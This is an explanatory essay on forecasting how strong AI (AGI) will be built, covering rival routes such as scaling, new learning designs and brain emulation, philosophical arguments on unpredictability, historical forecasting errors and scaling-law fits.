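# Predicting the route to strong AI: rival designs, the limits of forecasting, and how to prepare

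## Strong AI, and what predicting a route to it means

Strong AI is a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Most researchers now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and many of the largest AI organisations treat it as a target for the next decade. A route to strong AI is the kind of design and development that first produces it. Researchers disagree about what that route will be. Some expect larger versions of the systems companies already sell, others expect a learning method nobody has invented yet or a detailed copy of the brain, and some think nobody can know beforehand. Predicting the route matters because a laboratory or regulator that prepares for one kind of machine may end up facing another.

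The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, also used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. A machine could be strong AI in the sense of ability, outdoing people at every intellectual task, even if that thesis were false.

Even when writers define strong AI by ability alone, they disagree about how much ability it requires. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect several other definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it by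 ability at most economically valuable work. Some forecasting models require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a psychometric definition that scores a system across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scored 57 percent, with a critical deficit in long-term memory.

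The choice of definition can change the route as well as the date. Suppose a language model with no lasting memory came to do most paid work. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, and we would know the route. But it would not meet the psychometric definition, and the first system to do so might have a quite different design.

### The basic vocabulary

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. These weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and the largest networks have a trillion or more. Training sets the parameters, starting from random values. The network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and nudges each parameter in the direction that should reduce it. This repeats over an enormous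 number of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the process takes.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer's distinctive feature is attention, which compares each token with others in the text and weights them by relevance. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. This is one reason engineers keep looking for substitutes.

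Genewein and colleagues describe the current recipe in stages. Developers first train a large transformer to predict a huge body of human-made data, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Finally, they freeze the parameters. A model in use can still reason at length before it answers, look up documents or run other software, but it no longer learns by changing its parameters. Over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

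### The candidate routes

Scaled-up learning means using more computation, data and parameters, with modest improvements to the method. Its supporters rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. The most confident supporters, whom Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists", expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A new learning design would still have the machine learn from data, but would change what it learns or how. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models that predict text token by token cannot reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack sensory grounding, the ability to plan, and a world model, meaning an internal representation of how the surroundings change. His alternative would learn abstract representations by observing the world and would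 not generate tokens. Others in this camp expect smaller fixes to existing methods.

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan of it. Its builders would need to measure about 86 billion neurons and their connections well enough for the simulation to behave like the original, but they would not need a theory of intelligence. Progress on this route therefore depends more on microscopy and neuroscience than on machine learning.

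Engineers can also borrow ideas from the brain without copying any particular person's. Neuromorphic chips compute with units modelled on neurons, which usually exchange brief pulses. Brain-like AI uses the brain's learning principles and may run on ordinary processors. Lists of routes to strong AI often put the two together, but a neuromorphic chip could also run a fairly conventional network, so the choice of hardware doesn't determine how the machine learns.

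Predicting a route to strong AI is harder if several routes combine. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) name three trends: larger language models, new methods for particular functions such as planning and memory, and changes in the underlying technology, including neuromorphic and quantum computing. They expect these trends to reinforce one another. Even if scaling stalled, they argue, language models would remain as the interface between people and assemblies of other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect the later step from AGI to superintelligence to involve parallel progress on several pathways, with gains on one boosting the others. If the same is true of the step to AGI, there may be no single route to identify, even in hindsight.

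### Two early lists

The question of which route to take to strong AI is as old as the field. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), proposed testing a machine by conversation. At the end of the paper, Turing considered where to begin. One option was an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that "both approaches should be tried".

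Neither of Turing's suggested starting points quite describes how AI developed. Researchers did try chess, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could do little else. Language models only partly match his other suggestion. They learned English, but mostly from written text, and many gained the ability to process images and sound only later. Turing partly allowed for this when he pointed out that Helen Keller's education shows teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in some way.

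*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gives a longer list. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had a higher target, intelligence beyond the human, and saw four ways to reach it: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He took this variety as a further reason to expect superhuman intelligence. That argument is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would have removed most of the list. He thought amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, since evolution had already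 solved the hardest problems in people.

### Design, date and properties

A forecast about strong AI may concern which design arrives first, when it arrives, or what the machine will be like, such as how much it costs to run or whether its makers can follow its reasoning. People often confuse these questions and treat a date as if it implied a design. Vinge kept the two separate. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware, which committed him to no particular design. That window is still open. If a language model crossed his threshold in 2029, he would be right about the date even though he was wrong about which route was easier.

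Most of Turing's predictions can now be checked. He expected that by the end of the twentieth century a machine would play his conversation game satisfactorily, and said he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to write the program (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is roughly 1.1 × 10⁹), and then only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple child machine and educating it. He said its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and that what the machine learned would never be wholly certain.

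This is a good description of the systems that now hold conversations. Developers train them, cannot read off what the parameters mean, and live with their errors. His date was wrong, since the century ended without a machine that could play the game as he hoped. He was also wrong about the hardware. He thought that faster machines were probably unnecessary, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. A trillion parameters at eight binary digits each also take up 8,000 times his storage estimate, although today's largest models do far more than his game required. His case shows that someone can guess well about design and badly about timing, but one famous case proves little about forecasters in general, and "an appropriate course of education" is loose enough to fit many methods. The success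 of language models also hasn't settled how strong AI will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

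Some properties of a strong AI hardly depend on how it is built. Genewein and colleagues point out that the owners of any digital AI can copy it exactly, including its memory, and run it faster on faster machines. The same would be true of an emulated brain. Whether anyone can follow the AI's reasoning, or whether its motives resemble a person's, depends much more on how it is built.

### Why routes are hard to count

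One could count two candidate routes or ten, depending on how broadly each is defined. For example, the first item on Vinge's list, a computer that wakes up, covers scaled-up learning, any new learning design and arguably emulation.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics on which a large and active research community already works with frontier-scale models. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The paper classes Mamba and S4 as evolutions, although both designs replace attention, the defining mechanism of a transformer, with a running summary of the text. It classes neuromorphic hardware as a shift. World models appear in both categories, with explicit representations of them as a possible shift and robust internal ones as a research direction within the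 current paradigm.

Oddly, this way of sorting lets an idea change category simply because more people take it up. Genewein and colleagues' conclusion that predicting true shifts is "near impossible" also follows partly from the definition, which puts whatever a large community can already see coming in the other category. Ideas can also change category quickly. In November 2024, Maykish and colleagues classed step-by-step reasoning and document retrieval as new approaches, separate from scaling. Less than two years later, the DeepMind report treats both as ordinary parts of the current paradigm.

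Rival camps can therefore claim the same outcome. Scaling maximalists, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, allow for incremental improvements in algorithms, while the milder advocates of a paradigm shift expect targeted innovations on top of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. If strong AI came from a transformer with a new kind of memory, both camps could say they had been right.

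Anyone who bets on a route to strong AI has to write down what would count as that route, which is difficult. Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that simulates the bet, implied a 64 percent chance in April 2026, up from 56 percent the previous August. A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, stood at 90 percent in February 2025, though only 16 people had answered it. Different dates and small crowds may explain much of the gap, but some traders were also unsure what counted as a transformer. One Manifold user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which alternates attention with Mamba layers. Another asked, "Is Mamba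 a transformer?" in a similar Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*

Another trader on Manifold abandoned a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The outcome of a bet on architecture would not reflect that change, since the network would stay the same while the way it learns, arguably the larger part of the design, changed.

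Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 44 percent in February 2026, has a rule meant to close such gaps. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, qualifies. But some state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, are mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. If the first AGI were one of these, traders could argue from the rule either that it was a transformer or that it was the transformer's replacement.

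## The case that the route cannot be foreseen

If strong AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, traders cannot bet on that idea as they do on transformers, because no one can describe it. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that this kind of ignorance is a matter of logic, so more study would not remove it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a similarly pessimistic conclusion from historical cases in which inventors badly misjudged their own inventions a few years before making them.

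### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against historicism, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out its future course, as Marxists claimed to do. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, so there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics and historicism fails.

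The argument depends mainly on its premise about knowledge. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

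Popper accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had one, which he eventually published in 1982. He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it gets those results only by doing the work, and by then it is too late for a prediction. He thought the same held for a society of predictors. In the case of AI, the society is the research community and the result is the design of the first strong AI, which researchers could not predict completely and correctly without already having the design.

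MacIntyre made the point with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it. The claim applies only to what MacIntyre called "radical conceptual innovation", since people who already have wheels can easily predict larger ones.

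He gave three further reasons why human affairs are hard to predict, which The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists alongside the argument about the wheel. People cannot predict what they will do when they have not yet decided, they act partly on guesses about what others will do, and small accidents can have large effects. These reasons would make the route to strong AI uncertain even if it required no new concept. A laboratory may choose a design because a rival has announced one, or because it happens to own suitable chips. Manufacturers developed graphics processors for video games, and largely by luck the same chips turned out to be good at training neural networks.

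MacIntyre had earlier made a much broader claim in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that social science cannot explain its objects scientifically because they lack a kind of predictability that such explanation requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position because it would make social science impossible. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre allowed that people can make modest predictions and need them to live well. The case about AI doesn't depend on who was right, since it needs only the argument that no one can predict the invention of the wheel without already having conceived of it.

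### Predicting a solution without having it

The main objection is that a person can predict that a stated problem will be solved without knowing how. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television although they had no idea how to make a set. A Stone Age hunter tired of dragging carcasses could likewise have predicted that people would one day move heavy loads with much less effort, even if she could not have described the wheel.

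Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions the television reply but prefers a more direct one, that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we do not have now, so by definition we have none of it. People today may still correctly predict some of what scientists will later accept, but those predictions won't count as future knowledge in Popper's sense. The article compares a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article grants that people will probably discover a great deal that nobody now anticipates, but this is a reasonable guess from past experience, whereas Popper claimed to prove it by logic.

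The argument that the route cannot be foreseen holds only for its details. Nobody can fully describe a radically new design before someone has thought of it, because describing it fully amounts to thinking of it. But engineers can already describe scaled-up learning, and researchers can say what a scan for whole brain emulation would have to capture without knowing how to build the microscope. The limit applies fully only to a learning design that nobody has invented, and even then people can say some of what it would have to do, such as keep learning from experience.

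Neither philosopher gives a reason to think that strong AI needs a radically new idea. If it doesn't, the route may be foreseeable. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, which state that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His argument doesn't rule out a conditional forecast, such as one that a model will make fewer errors if it gets ten times the computation.

### Yudkowsky on the missing pieces

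Whether strong AI needs new ideas, and how many, is an empirical question. In 2017 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that nobody could answer it. He was responding to researchers who said confidently that strong AI was decades away. To know that, he reasoned, they would have to know what was missing and how hard each missing piece was to obtain, and people rarely know this until they have solved the problem. In his view, a researcher who says "fifty years" mostly means that she doesn't see how to do it, and she would feel the same if the invention were two years away.

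Yudkowsky's argument was about dates, but it applies even more directly to routes, because a forecast of the route would consist mostly of a list of the missing pieces. Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI, and say that the field is working frantically to add what it lacks: much longer context, working memory, learning that continues after training, and robust decision-making in interactive environments. Researchers can name these abilities without knowing which mechanisms will provide them. They also don't know whether the list is complete, because a model with all of these abilities might have a further defect that current defects hide.

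Yudkowsky also argued that progress depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team assembled the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi could see that it would soon work, but a physicist outside the project might well have said that nuclear energy was fifty years off.

An outsider who sees no sign of strong AI still learns something from its absence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some laboratory is within two years of it, and a 60 percent chance that she would have heard about such a project. If she has heard nothing, and would never hear a false report, the chance falls to about 9 percent (0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8)). But if laboratories keep secrets well and she would have heard only 10 percent of the time, it falls only to about 18 percent. Her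 conclusion depends on how well she thinks laboratories keep secrets, which is hard to judge from outside.

A third argument is that research tools improve quickly. Researchers who find their work slow and painful tend to think that strong AI must be very far off, but they are judging by this year's tools. In an informal Twitter poll, Yudkowsky asked how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Measurements of computing costs also suggest rapid improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation required for a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. At those rates, the cost of a given result falls about 1,800-fold in five years (4.5⁵).

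The same estimates also count somewhat against the idea that progress comes in unforeseeable leaps. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes, and much less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If future progress follows the same pattern, nobody will be able to list the improvements in advance, but strong AI may still be recognisably descended from today's systems.

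Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that strong AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a program that gets 80 or 90 percent of Winograd schemas right. These are sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to, and programs were then getting 50 to 60 percent of them right. Within about six weeks, a paper reported up to 70 percent.

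The prediction about Winograd schemas seems to have held, but narrowly. A language model reached 90 percent in mid-2019, some months after the two years had run out. Yudkowsky concluded that if the two-year problem is hard, the ten-year problem is "laughably hard". This is persuasive for predictions of particular achievements, but a longer horizon does not always make prediction harder. An actuary cannot say whether a given customer will die next year, but can say much more about whether that customer will die within fifty years.

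He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers in which changing the wording of one question changed the answer by 77 years. One group, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. A different group, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave the same chance within 121 years. The second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, so some of the gap may come from a wish to be consistent with those estimates. Even so, researchers with a settled view of the future would not have given such different answers.

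Successes along the way are also hard to interpret, because the first impressive tasks that programs accomplish tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Researchers mainly learned from Deep Blue's narrow methods that chess was easier than they had thought. Someone who had expected that only a machine that thought like a person could win at chess would have been wrong about the route, and would have found out only after Deep Blue won. Yudkowsky took more notice of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, because its techniques were fairly general, but he did not claim to know how far the field still was from strong AI.

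### The arithmetic of surprise

An event can surprise even a forecaster who knows its exact probability. Suppose that strong AI has a constant 5 percent chance (its hazard rate) of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already. This is like rolling a twenty-sided die once a year until it lands on one. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years. The median, the point by which arrival is as likely as not, is about 13.5 years. The chance that strong AI has not arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95. The average is higher than the median because some waits are very long. In 13 percent of cases, strong AI would still not have arrived after 40 years.

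Suppose an invention arrives when a 20-sided die, rolled once a year, comes up one. Each roll is independent, so after ten years without a one, the average further wait is still 20 years. A forecaster who gives an expected wait of 20 years every January is correct every time, including the January before the invention arrives. She can foresee that her last forecast will look foolish, but she can't avoid it. So an expert who said "decades away" shortly before an invention did not necessarily show bad judgement. Her forecast is no reason for reassurance either, since a 5 percent chance each year implies a 23 percent chance within five years.

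Forecasting gets harder if the forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose she gives equal odds to 10 percent a year and 1 percent a year. Her expected wait is then 55 years (the average of 10 and 100). Ten years without strong AI would make the lower rate more likely, and by Bayes' rule her expected wait would rise to about 75 years. If strong AI arrived the following year, her estimate would have been moving in the wrong direction for a decade, even though she had made no mistake.

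Unlike with dice, people developing a technology sometimes know what remains to be done. If strong AI needed exactly ten steps that took two years each on average, the expected wait would also begin at 20 years, but it would fall by two years with each completed step, and observers would know that strong AI was getting closer.

If we don't know how many breakthroughs strong AI requires, we learn much less from one more. Suppose each breakthrough has a one-in-four chance of being the last one needed. On average, four remain, and if the next isn't the last, four still remain on average. Or suppose that any number from one to ten is equally likely, which gives an average of 5.5. After one breakthrough that isn't enough, the average number remaining is 5, a drop of only half a breakthrough. The estimate can even go up. Someone who gives equal odds to two and twenty expects eleven, but if two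 breakthroughs come and strong AI does not, she must now expect eighteen more.

Yudkowsky expected the field to stay in roughly this position until very near the end, which is one reason he expected no agreed warning. But the calculation only counts breakthroughs, and researchers also learn from them. If a new method gave models lasting memory, researchers could test the improved models and see what they still failed at. How much this helps depends on how well today's failures reveal the remaining ones.

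None of these calculations assumes anything about the design. Engineers might know which method will work and still have the same chance of success each year, because they are waiting for a lucky experiment. The calculations explain why strong AI could arrive unexpectedly, but not whether its design would be a surprise.

### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky's historical examples, aeroplanes and nuclear energy, are fairly accurate, but they support a narrower conclusion than they first appear to.

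In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Other versions of the remark have him saying "not within our lifetime" or not for a thousand years, so the figure is unreliable, but the brothers were certainly discouraged. Their glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In the following months they tested some 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and found out what was wrong, and in December 1903 they flew.

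Wilbur Wright was wrong about the date of the first powered flight but not about the route. He and his brother were already working with fixed wings, which they twisted to control the machine. George Cayley, an English baronet, had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, more than a century before that flight. But other inventors favored flapping wings or airships, and an observer in 1850 would have had trouble telling that Cayley's design was the one to back. We may have the same trouble with AI. There are so many candidates that someone has probably described the right route already, but that doesn't help unless the rest of us can tell who it is.

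In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of obtaining power by transforming atoms as "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released, and he was right about that method. Yudkowsky presents the remark as being about fission, which was not discovered until the end of 1938. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the possibility of atomic energy more seriously than his public remark suggests. If Rutherford made a mistake, it was to judge the prospect of atomic power by the only method he knew.

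A newspaper report of the speech irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. He soon thought of another way. If a neutron struck an atom of some element and released two neutrons, those could strike two more atoms and release four, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element would sustain it. This is a strong example of the television objection, because Szilard foresaw the principle as well as the goal.

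Szilard did not foresee which element would work. For years he pursued the wrong ones, first beryllium and later indium. He had been right about the principle for five years, but he gave up on it after the indium experiments failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, and suggested withdrawing it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had already found what he was missing. A few days earlier in Berlin, they had detected barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear evidence that the uranium nucleus can split.

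Fermi's case is weaker. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from Szilard's later recollections. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. At the time, nobody had shown that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University, some of them Fermi's own, suggested that it might, and in December 1942 his reactor ran. Events given a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so this outcome alone doesn't show that his estimate was bad. Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi put fission power fifty years off, but admits to not having kept the source.

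One could object that people remember these cases because they are striking. People seldom retell the story of an engineer who correctly said that something would take thirty years. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, noting that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. The examples also include only inventions that eventually worked, so they leave out forecasts that were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The stories show that even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it badly. Measuring how often they do would require a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

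### Paradigm shifts in AI

Genewein and colleagues call true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict when discussing the later path from human-level AGI to superintelligence. They are more confident about AGI itself. They write that its likely architecture is now "more concrete than ever (but not certain)", and they expect that reaching it will require some further evolution of present methods.

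The remark is partly true by definition, so it has the same weakness that Mises Wire found in Popper's argument. It gives no evidence about whether strong AI will need a paradigm shift.

Genewein and colleagues think researchers are likely to make a paradigm shift when they hit a ceiling with the current paradigm. If so, a long stall in progress would make a shift more likely, but we still couldn't tell which one was coming. They suggest that a shift might bring much better use of data or energy, or overcome limits on what present architectures can compute. They also list possible methods, including analog computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning, but present these as speculation. Like the people who predicted television, they are surer of what the invention would do than of how it would work. To reduce the uncertainty, they recommend studying the limits of superintelligence in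 general, since such results would hold for any design.

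## The case that the route is already visible: learning at scale

Popper's argument does not apply to a design that already exists. If the supporters of scaled-up learning are right, we can already see most of the route, and the main uncertainty is how long it is.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers have built in. During one research project, the supply of computation looks roughly fixed, so a researcher who wants better results adds what she knows about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold each year, it grows about 58-fold in ten years (1.5¹⁰), and by then a cruder method that can use the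 extra computation may have overtaken hers.

Sutton gave four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concluded that two methods, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

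The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that the winning systems still needed a great deal of human ingenuity. Vision networks, for example, succeeded because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. The transformer is a human design too. Sutton also chose his examples from contests that general methods won, and did not count general methods that used computation for years and achieved little.

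Even if Sutton is right, his lesson favours a broad class of methods rather than a particular design. It counts against building human knowledge into AI by hand, but it fits any learning system that can use more computation. Sutton has since argued that language models are the wrong path, because they learn from human text rather than from their own experience. Supporters of scaling therefore need separate evidence that the present design will keep improving.

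### What the scaling law predicts

Developers measure a language model's error by its loss. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with this formula:

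L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name will follow "my sister is called". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the data. Both terms shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow. With α at about 0.34, each doubling of the parameters removes about a fifth of what remains of A/N^α.

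The formula helps developers divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data, since compute is roughly 6 × N × D. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were.

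"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used results from smaller models to forecast the best model size for the amount of computation used to train Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The researchers then tested the forecast by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

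The constants were less secure than the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit turned out to be poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, while the new fit agrees with 20. The published constants were also rounded. Writing β as 0.28 when it should have been 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical training set. The unrounded constants are these:

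| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, the newer fit gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. For Gopher it gives 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996. Gopher has the smaller size penalty, but loses more by having seen less text. The same calculation for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, and so a hundred times its computation, shows what further scaling should buy:

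| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The two fits rank the models in the same order but give different limits on improvement. The older fit gives the hypothetical model a loss of 1.806, which is below 1.817, the newer fit's lower limit for a model of any size. On the newer fit, a hundredfold increase in computation reduces Chinchilla's average uncertainty only slightly, from the equivalent of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.6.

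*Meta Models* (2026) reports a later test of such forecasts over larger jumps in scale, using Delphi, a family of models that share one training recipe. The researchers fitted several methods to 81 small runs and predicted the losses of seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times as much computation as any of the 81. A Chinchilla-type formula was off by 0.149 on average, the Delphi team's own earlier forecast by 0.018, and a statistical model that learned corrections to the formula by 0.009. An error of 0.149 is larger than the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in the table above, though the comparison is rough because the text was different.

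Careful forecasters can predict loss well at several hundred times the scale they have studied, but the plain formula is less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew with the gap in computation between the scale studied and the scale predicted. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small uncertainty in an exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical survey of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

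### From average error to abilities

A precise forecast of the loss would still leave out most of what we want to know about strong AI. The loss is an average over all tokens, and the token that decides whether a proof is correct counts no more than a comma, so a large gain in ability could change the loss too little to distinguish from noise. Suppose one token in 10,000 needs real reasoning, and a larger model gives the correct token a 90 percent probability in those cases instead of 10 percent. Its loss falls by about 0.0002 (ln 9 ÷ 10,000), less than a hundredth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

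Even scores on simple tests are hard to derive from the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines multiple-choice tests. As a model's training compute grows, the probability it gives to the right answer usually rises in a regular way. But its score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of a few particular wrong answers, which change too. In one set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated strongly with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. The share fell to 40 percent when that probability was measured relative to the other options, and fell further when answers were simply marked right or wrong.

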